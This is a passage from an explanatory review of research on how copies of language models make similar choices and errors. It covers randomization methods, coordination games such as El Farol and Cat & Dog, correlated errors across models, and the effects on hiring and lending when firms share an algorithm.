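Ballestero and colleagues ran two further tests of this. In the first, each model had to draw one answer uniformly at random from its own list of up to 100 valid answers on a topic. The researchers compared these draws with each other and with the answers from the ordinary divergence arm:

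| Pairing | Two copies | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to differ | 27% | 9% |
| Both drawing from a list | 12% | 4% |
| One drawing, the other told to differ | 4% | 3% |

The 4% for copies in the last row is about as low as the human rate, but it overstates how well the models randomize. The two copies have different instructions. One copy looks for an answer that the other player won't think of, while the second picks from a list, so they tend to favor different answers. Even copies that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could avoid each other if their instructions differed. To use this method in practice, someone would have to decide which copy gets which instruction, which already breaks the symmetry between them.

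The 12% is the fairer measure, because both copies have the same instructions. Uniform draws from these lists would match about 2% of the time, so agreement among copies told to differ was about 25 percentage points too high. Listing and drawing removed 15 of those points and left 10. By this rough calculation, imperfect randomness accounts for at least two-fifths of the excess.

The cause of the other three-fifths is harder to identify. Ballestero's team conclude that the models are capable of doing better and that their difficulty with randomizing doesn't fully explain their poor results. The models may indeed not have been trying to randomize until the prompt told them to. But the lists also add randomness, because two copies that write their cities in different orders may well name different cities even if both pick number 42. An extra condition that asked for a random answer without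 a list would have helped separate these explanations.

In the second test, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each one allowed. The lowest temperatures raised agreement significantly in all three arms. The highest temperatures reduced it in all three, but not significantly, and people were still better at giving different answers.

The earlier example of three cities shows why turning the temperature up might do less than turning it down. At a temperature close to zero the copies always agreed, but doubling the temperature lowered their agreement by only 9 percentage points. With only ten models, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had to leave out models that wrote unintelligible text at extreme settings, so the results don't cover them.

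### Random numbers from outside

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to make their choice. The models called the standard random function, but their answers were still far from uniform, probably because the software started every run from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always include the necessary line of code. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at nearly the same moment could favor the same numbers. The researchers suggest giving models a random number tool that keeps its place in the sequence between calls.

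A simpler method is to put a random number in the prompt as a seed. In one example, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colors: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. Multiplying by 7 gives about 4.48, and dropping the fraction leaves 4, which is purple when counting from zero. The model only has to do the arithmetic, and Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass the test for uniform digits. When models chose their own seeds, the bias returned.

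For copies, each prompt needs its own number, or they will all answer purple.

### Random strings written by the model

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a way to get much of the benefit of an outside source of randomness without using one. Their prompt tells a model to write a random string of characters first and then use it to choose. The models came up with their own methods for turning the string into a choice. One common method was to add up the characters' standard numeric codes, divide by the number of options and keep the remainder.

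Suppose a copy has to choose among five cities, numbered 0 to 4, and writes the string "k7Q". Its character codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the copy names city 3. A second copy that writes "k7R" gets 244 and names city 4. A third that writes "Q7k" gets 243 again, because the order of the characters doesn't affect the sum. Some models avoided this by giving each position a different weight, a method called a rolling hash.

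A longer string helps because moderate biases in the individual characters mostly cancel out in the sum. Misaki and Akiba prove this for characters chosen independently. For example, if the remainder from each character has a total variation distance of 0.3 from uniform, a choice among five options based on 16 characters has a distance of at most 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.0003.

The method improved results in 24 of 25 comparisons across five models, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a real random number generator. With it, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The method also helped with open-ended requests, which are more like naming a city. DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 distinct answers out of eight to the same request, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked for diversity and 5.6 with the temperature raised to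 1.

Smaller models sometimes get the arithmetic wrong, and a model may take a shortcut, such as using only the string's first character. A more basic problem is that the strings are not very random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random strings made from 95 possible characters. All six favored some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. When Qwen3.5-27B used Misaki and Akiba's method, it repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

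Guo's team propose that the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. Strings of 16 characters give 16 binary digits, which the model converts into a number between 0 and 1. A preference for certain characters matters less here because it affects both strings equally, so each is equally likely to have the higher code. Ties count as 0, which causes a small bias. For example, a model that chose evenly among 29 characters would write 1 about 48% of the time.

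This method, dual-seed comparison, was closest to the intended distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. The researchers also had Qwen3.5-9B write multiple-choice questions, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. The last column shows how often two independent questions would have the same correct letter, based on these averages:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Same letter |
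|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 20% | 64% | 13% | 47% |
| One string | 15% | 32% | 38% | 16% | 29% |
| Two strings | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 25% |

Comparing two strings reduces bias, but it can't make copies choose differently if they write the same text. At a temperature of zero, two copies with the same prompt would normally write the same pair of strings, get the same number and make the same choice. Misaki and Akiba found that long reasoning can produce complicated strings even at that setting, but this doesn't help if both copies write the same strings.

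Higher temperatures make identical strings less likely, but a model that often starts its strings the same way can still repeat part of one. Even when their strings are completely independent, two copies choosing among five cities will pick the same one a fifth of the time.

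## Does the result hold in other games and for newer models?

Copies of a language model also match more easily than they differ in several other games, though most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Two models released in 2026 do well at differing when the prompt gives the players different numbers. In some games, copies fail to match because each acts as if they shared a convention when they don't.

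### When the players have numbers

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, researchers at McGill University had 13 models play seven kinds of two-player game against copies of themselves. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are commercial models from 2026. The other 11 are open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each game lasted one round and had 2 to 10 options, and the researchers told each player in the prompt that the other was the same model.

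Because payoffs vary from game to game, the researchers convert each pair's combined payoff, *a*, into a score from −1 to 1:

score = (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*,

score = (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if *a* is less than *N*.

*O* is the best possible combined payoff and *W* is the worst. *N* is the combined payoff in the Nash equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, or in the worst such equilibrium if there are several. A score of 0 means the pair's combined payoff was *N*.

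The same score can mean very different success rates in different games. This table shows what it takes to reach each score with ten options, if success pays each player 1 and failure pays nothing:

| Score | Success rate when matching pays | Success rate when differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 45% |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

In a divergence game, a score of −0.5 means the players differ half as often as they would if they chose uniformly at random. If each topic had 100 options, the copies that Ballestero and colleagues told to differ would score about −0.26, and the people about −0.03.

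Several open models, including three of Google's Gemma models, scored below −0.5 in the divergence game but had positive scores when the game rewarded matching. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the divergence game, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did far better than the open models. Larger open models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The high scores don't show that these newer models can differ without help. Copies with identical prompts can't average more than 0 in a simple divergence game, so a score of 0.86 means something distinguished the players. The researchers write in their discussion that the players had no index to break the tie, but according to their methods section, they queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the copies shared a rule for using those numbers, they could differ every time.

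The scores do show that the newer models could use their different roles to make different choices. That isn't trivial, since the open models had the same numbers and mostly failed to use them.

Each player also listed a probability for every option instead of drawing one at random, and the researchers calculated the average payoff from the two lists. A model could choose uniformly by writing 10% next to each of ten options, which would score exactly 0. The open models that scored below −0.5 therefore did so because they put too much probability on the same options, not because they were bad at random sampling.

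Identical reasoning can also hurt copies that are trying to match, because it leads them to the same choice only when they are in the same position. In battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option, but each has a different favorite. If both copies choose their own favorite, they fail to match. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in this game.

### Larger teams

The McGill researchers also had the open models play in groups of four to six agents, divided into two teams. The researchers left out Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost, so the study doesn't show how newer models would have done in these groups.

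With two options, eight of the 11 models scored below 0 both in a game that penalized crowding and in one that rewarded the teams for making similar choices. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 in the crowding game, much higher than the others. With three options, most models scored below 0 in nearly every game, usually between −0.07 and −0.26. Neither DeepSeek-R1 14B nor Gemma 4 e4B kept a clear advantage, except in a game where each team had to reach a target.

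These team results are weaker evidence about matching than the two-player results. The team matching game rewarded teams for splitting their members between the options in similar proportions, which is more complicated than two players naming the same city. Each team game also had only eight or nine trials.

### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the El Farol problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the problem, the bar is enjoyable unless too many people come, and everyone decides at the same time whether to go, without talking to anyone else. As in a divergence game, players do badly if they all make the same choice. However, they only need the right number of people to stay home, not a different option for each player.

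Arthur's simulated bar-goers each had several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week". *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes how attendance in this setup hovers near the bar's limit. When few people go, more of the rules predict an empty bar and attendance rises. When the bar is crowded, fewer do and attendance falls. Attendance balances out this way because people use different rules. If everyone used the same rule and it predicted an empty bar, they would all go.

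Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on small versions of the problem. The game was a simplified picture of AI agents sharing a limited supply of electricity or computing power. In each round, every agent saw recent attendance figures and chose whether to go to the bar or stay away. An agent gained a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when the bar was too full, and otherwise lost a point. The agents did not know that the others were language models.

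The researchers compared the models with agents that toss a weighted coin and go with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With three agents and one place, each goes a third of the time. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one goes is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The bar is therefore too full with probability

1 − 8/27 − 12/27 = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%.

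A fair coin would overload the same bar 50% of the time.

Mori and Johnson compared smaller and larger models using four agents and a bar with room for two. The weighted coin is fair in this setting, and if every agent flipped it, three or four would go and overfill the bar in 5/16 ≈ 31% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overfilled it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

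This doesn't establish that larger models are worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not fully control the comparison, because their 43 runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they grouped the agents by behavior, 19 of the 20 agents in four-agent runs with larger models fell into a group that went to an overloaded bar in 21% of rounds on average. But if the bar was overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have gone to an overloaded bar in at least 54% of rounds. The two results may come from different runs.

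### Why was the bar so full?

The payoffs explain some of the crowding. If the other three agents each decide by tossing a fair coin, an agent who goes wins half the time, while one who stays wins only when all three others go, which happens one time in eight. So each agent has a reason to go more than half the time.

Suppose that all four go with the same probability *p*. Going and staying are equally good when

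(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³,

which gives a *p* of about 65%. At that rate, the bar is too full about 57% of the time. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to this, so they did about as well as self-interested players who randomize perfectly. The larger models did worse. This conflict between private and shared interests doesn't arise in Ballestero's divergence game, where the players win or lose together.

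Mori and Johnson suggest that agents who reason alike about the same attendance figures attend or stay home on the same nights. If the decisions of every pair of agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of attendance is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they decided independently, where *N* is the number of agents. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so very full and very empty nights become more common.

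But correlation alone can't explain the larger models' result. If at least three agents go in 72.5% of rounds, average attendance is at least 0.725 × 3 ≈ 2.2, which is more than the two places available. The agents must have gone too often, whether or not their choices were correlated.

Personality prompts had a similar effect. With three agents and one place, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents in a run the same personality:

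| Personality | Rounds in which the bar was too full |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

The correlations between the agents' moves were small in all four cases. The bar can be overloaded often without large correlations, since three agents who each went 80% of the time, independently of one another, would overload it 90% of the time. The optimists went at similar rates, but their choices of particular nights were only weakly related. Even the contrarians, whose prompt told them to do the opposite of what most people would do, overloaded the bar more often than agents flipping fair coins would.

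A lower overload rate isn't always a success either, because some cautious agents stayed home so often that they never got a place in 100 rounds.

### Does seeing past rounds help?

When copies play repeatedly, a chance difference in one round can help them differ in the next. But they may also react identically to the same history.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) found signs of the second problem. They had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games for 20 rounds, and varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. When the copies saw more, the group tended to do better in a matching game but worse in a version of El Farol. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the extra information made the copies crowd the bar and then avoid it at the same time as each other.

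The result may be milder when agents can talk to one another. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let 20 agents message one another, and Mori and Johnson describe attendance in that study as settling slightly above the bar's limit.

Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) tested in *LoopBench* whether copies can break a deadlock over time. They arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colors, different from its neighbors' colors. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one pair of neighbors will always share a color. If all the agents start with the same color and all switch, they match again in the other color, and this can repeat forever.

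The game lasted 15 rounds. In each round, agents saw their own and their neighbors' past colors and could write private notes to themselves for the next round. The first number in each cell of the table measures how close the group stayed to the minimum of one clash. A score of 0 means the group did not improve on its starting position, and 100 means it stayed at the minimum throughout. The second number is the percentage of steps in which the number of clashes did not rise.

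| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 / 99 | 58 / 100 | 70 / 99 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 / 99 | 4 / 92 | 3 / 89 |
| Random choice | 69 / 87 | 54 / 85 | 50 / 67 |
| Simple rule that updates 30% of the time | 75 / 89 | 80 / 93 | 83 / 93 |

GPT-4.1 Nano hardly ever escaped the deadlock. Its second number is high only because a group with the maximum number of clashes can't get any worse. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did escape, but in the small rings it came only slightly closer to the minimum than random choice did. Its clearer advantage was that it rarely undid its progress. A simple program that used no language model and often kept its color came closer to the minimum than o3 in every ring.

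The notes help explain how o3 escaped. Agents began with the rule of choosing a color their neighbors weren't using. After several rounds of switching back and forth, some wrote that they should wait a turn before switching. If agents with the same color all waited, they would go on clashing. But in one ring of five, three agents held their colors while the other two kept switching, which was enough to break the tie. The copies had started to write different notes, probably because of randomness in sampling, and the notes carried that difference into later rounds.

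Parsaee and colleagues also gave each agent an ID number. In a brief test with newer models, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed using the numbers to decide who should switch, which is a standard solution in computer science. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached the minimum in a ring of three. This test is fairly easy, though, because three agents choosing by coin toss have a 75% chance of reaching the minimum in any given round.

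Copies of some models reliably act differently from each other when the game has both roles and repeated rounds. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had two agents pass each other in a tunnel with a spot where only one fits. The game was based on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage as each tried to let the other through. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast avoided serious delay in all 50 attempts and copies of GPT-5.2 in 98% of them, although GPT-5.2 took about three turns longer on average. Both models had more trouble with a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it too long. Grok 4.1 Fast failed to cross it efficiently in 14% of attempts and GPT-5.2 in 10%.

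### Copies that don't share a convention

So far, the main danger for copies has been choosing the same thing. Hayler's team also studied Cat & Dog, a game in which copies need to follow the same convention but often don't.

One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The other, Bob, is behind a wall and tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess, which wins 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit for half a point. They share all gains and losses.

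The players earn 10 points if they both take the light to mean "cat" or both take it to mean "dog". If Alice doesn't know how Bob will read the light, she should remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Copies should have an advantage here, because if one copy uses the light to mean "cat", the other probably does too. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light for the cat, so it could coordinate with itself, though not reliably with other models.

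Hayler and colleagues tested whether other models could do the same by adding to the prompt that both players were the same model in different roles. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Instead, it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob couldn't tell from it which animal Alice had seen. If Bob guessed, he would be right half the time, for an average of 0 points instead of the guaranteed 5.

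Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also became less careful when told that their partner was a copy. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%.

The models seem to have assumed that a copy would understand them, without working out a convention for both animals. Alice sees only one animal in each game, so a copy that sees a cat may decide that the light obviously means "cat", while a copy that sees a dog may decide that it means "dog". The copies reason in the same way but use incompatible signals because they see different animals.

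Even copies with the same information can choose different conventions. Hayler's team asked five models to write programs that could play both Alice and Bob, and then paired programs from separate runs of the same model. The table shows the average score when a program played with itself and when it played with another program by the same model:

| Model | With itself | With another run's program |
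|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 |

Each average in the last column comes from only three pairs, so the ranking means little. But the negative scores show that separate runs of a model sometimes settled on opposite conventions, so such a model can't rely on its copies to agree. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" means "cat". Others treat "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "on" means "dog".

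Newer models were not consistently more careful. The researchers tested three of them as Alice without mentioning copies, and varied how much they reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall between 6% and 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Grok 4.5 removed it between 26% and 49% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning setting, but removed it 74% of the time at the highest. More reasoning helped all three, whereas it had mostly made two smaller models worse.

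### Where matching works and where it fails

Models choosing from a list match well when they notice the same feature of it. In the experiment by Aharon and colleagues, one question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People from Nottingham tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Choosing 1979 helps models match each other if they notice this, but it fails with people because most of them don't notice.

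When several features stand out, knowing which one the partner will use matters more than reasoning at length. In another question, players chose from five times of the week. The great majority of people trying to match a partner chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When Aharon's team told the models that they and their partners were from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and matched about 95% of the time.

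The same hint didn't help when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favored Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. But this prompt comes close to telling the players the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would match on their own.

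Giving matching answers can also help players divide things between them. Aharon's team used a game in which two players have positions on a board with several discs. Each player says who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The players' positions suggest the obvious rule of giving each disc to the nearer player.

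When the researchers matched the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with recorded choices by students, the two sides earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for pairs of students. A program that always followed the nearest-player rule earned about 66 with the students. Like the numbered players in the McGill experiment, the model could divide things up when the situation gave the two sides different positions, but it was playing with people rather than copies of itself.

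### Which parts of the finding generalize?

Copies in identical positions tend to make the same choice, whether or not that helps them, and this is the best-supported part of the original finding. The McGill experiment found the same tendency in small open models without requiring them to sample at random. The deadlocks in LoopBench are a version of the same problem over several rounds.

Copies don't always agree. In Cat & Dog, being copies didn't help when the model had no strong favorite among the possible conventions or when the two players saw different things.

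The distinction between primary and strategic monoculture has been tested less. Aharon's team included a condition with no reward for matching but did not test agents on giving different answers. The McGill, El Farol, LoopBench and Cat & Dog experiments had no condition without an incentive, so they show how well agents did but not how much the incentive changed their behavior.

The evidence that models are worse than people at differing also still comes mainly from Ballestero's experiment. None of the other studies that required agents to differ gave people the same task, or gave the newest models an open-ended question with identical prompts and no numbers, roles or history. GPT-5.6 Luna scored high with a cue, and a fair test without one would have to leave out even the words "Player 1".

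## When do similar choices become shared failures?

Similar choices do harm when several agents try to use something only one of them can use, repeat one another's work, or all make the same mistake. Evidence that models do one of these things is not evidence that they do the others.

In a collision, each choice can be sensible on its own. Going to a bar is a good choice unless too many others go too, as often happened in Mori and Johnson's experiments. The agreement rate measures this harm directly, so the results of Ballestero and colleagues apply to collisions with the fewest extra assumptions.

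Duplication wastes effort. Suppose ten copies of a model each choose one file in a program to check for bugs. Each copy has a 52% chance of choosing the same favorite file, and otherwise chooses a file that no other copy chooses. They then collide about as often as copies told to differ did on average in Ballestero's experiment, and together they check about 5.8 files instead of ten. The repeated checks may still be useful, but only if the copies miss different bugs.

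Shared mistakes are harder to measure than agreement because some agreement is harmless, as when two models both correctly name the capital of Peru. Measuring shared failure requires counting how often the models are wrong together.

### What are ten opinions worth?

Averaging several estimates usually helps because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose that each of *n* estimates has an error with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is then

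(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Collecting more hardly helps:

| Correlation | Worth of 10 estimates | Worth of 100 estimates | Upper limit |
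|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit exists because each estimate's error has a part shared with all the others and a part of its own, and *r* is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but not the shared one, so the average of any number of these estimates is never more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent ones.

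Copies of one model that answer the same question have independent sampling noise, but they share the model's systematic errors. Asking a thousand copies for a town's population gives a precise estimate of the model's typical answer, which may be far from the true population.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Developers often combine different models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models differ enough for this to work. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

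| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

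More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the developer. They don't establish why, but they cite evidence that different models come to represent information in similar ways, which might lead them to the same mistakes. They also mention, as a limitation of their measure, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. When a good model misses a question, it may choose the nearly correct answer, while a weak one could choose almost any answer.

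The comparison with random wrong answers has a weakness like the one Jo and colleagues found in other measures of monoculture, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. If every model independently chose among three wrong answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two models would agree 54% of the time, not far below the figure for Helm. But the cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone who plans to rely on several models, because the models' errors won't cancel out either way.

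Models that make similar choices can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

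Voting did better than 11 of the 15 models, so the researchers are only partly right to conclude that it doesn't help because the models fail together. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote scored nearly ten points higher. It lost to the top four models partly because weaker models could outvote them. Shared errors still reduced the vote's accuracy a lot, since 15 models that were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

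At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. This is very weak evidence that the group "knows" the answers, though Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not seen or a ruling issued after their training. Adding a more unusual model to the vote wouldn't supply the missing document. One answer option also contradicted itself, reading "thirty percent (10%)".

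Shared mistakes can also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim's team used some of the most accurate models as judges, treating their answers as correct. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

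### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even under ordinary conditions and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a model of two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The two recruiters make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

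Suppose that 100 people apply and one of them is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter ranks this person first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. A ranking that doesn't put the person first puts them at a random lower place, so a second firm using the same ranking will almost certainly miss them too. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over going first and going second:

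| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival chooses. But if both firms use it, one of them hires the outstanding candidate about 70% of the time. If both relied on their recruiters instead, the chance would be 75%, because the second recruiter might spot someone the first one missed. The chance is highest, at 85%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would then want to switch to the algorithm.

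The algorithm does this kind of damage only if it ranks the outstanding candidate first between about 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own recruiter. Above it, two firms sharing the algorithm would do better than two firms with recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though their combined outcome would be better if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. A firm that hires after another must also do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

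In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the loss for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. The price of anarchy is the best total value the firms could achieve divided by the worst total they can end up with when each pursues its own interest. They prove that it is at most 2, so the firms always get at least half of the best possible value. In the example, it is 85/70, or about 1.2.

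The bound they find reassuring assumes, roughly, that for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. A ranking with a systematic bias, such as one that usually puts people with career gaps below less able candidates, violates this assumption. The possible loss grows with the size of the violation and has no upper limit. The questions on Colombian law that most models got wrong suggest that language models can have such biases, although those questions were not about hiring.

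Models can also fail together because they were trained on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several accurate models trained on one dataset and ask how often all of them will be wrong about the same person. Suppose a group of well-qualified people makes up one in 1,000 applicants. A random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. Every model trained on it may then reject members of the group, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. Training more models on the same data wouldn't help. The dataset would need about 4,600 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%.

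When a model's errors come from random choices made during training, training again on the same data can help. Similarly, running another copy of a language model may correct a mistake that came from unlucky sampling, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

### Does a shared algorithm shut people out?

A common objection to monoculture is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés. All the firms ranked applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share that would get none from just five or six firms ranking independently. If all the firms used one model, the same quarter of applicants would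 get every interview and the other 75% would get none.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that what matters is who gets a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. When firms share a ranking and hire in turn, the first firm's runner-up gets the next job, but when they use different rankings, someone who comes second in all of them can end up with nothing.

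They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group. That would be true if every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom. But if no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't exclude an entire group, while a mixture still could, because people can be excluded without coming last in any ranking.

A second simulation by Kim's team partly supports this reply. In it, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half went without one in every version. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the applicants it ranked highest received many offers and could choose among them. Sending out many applications also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all the firms used the same model, and seven times as likely when firms ranked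 applicants at random.

The firms, however, did worse when they all used one randomly chosen model than when they used a variety of models. They did best with recent models from five developers. These models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed that disadvantage.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply depends on the number of places being fixed. They accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed pass mark, people would have a better chance when the algorithms differed, but they point out that this means assuming more jobs. A similar assumption may be reasonable in lending, because if every bank turns down the same applicant, the banks may lend less rather than give the loan to someone else. The exclusion objection therefore seems stronger for loans than for jobs.

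Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. They describe a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm has its own algorithm, all equally accurate and with independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best candidates. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that firms could keep this benefit by combining their algorithms into one and sharing the result, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Combining algorithms also helps only if they make different errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding nine more algorithms to the first improves accuracy less than adding one whose errors are independent.

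Employers may also all pursue the same top candidates at the same time, in which case many of their searches will fail. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this as a small exception to their argument and cite work by Baek and colleagues on how firms with a shared algorithm might act strategically to reduce the congestion. A firm might, for instance, approach someone further down the list. Firms don't need to do this in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because the second firm can see whom the first one hired.

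### Do language models trade as a herd?

Financial regulators worry that investors who consult similar models will all buy or sell at once. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* lists warnings from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England, but notes that evidence is scarce.

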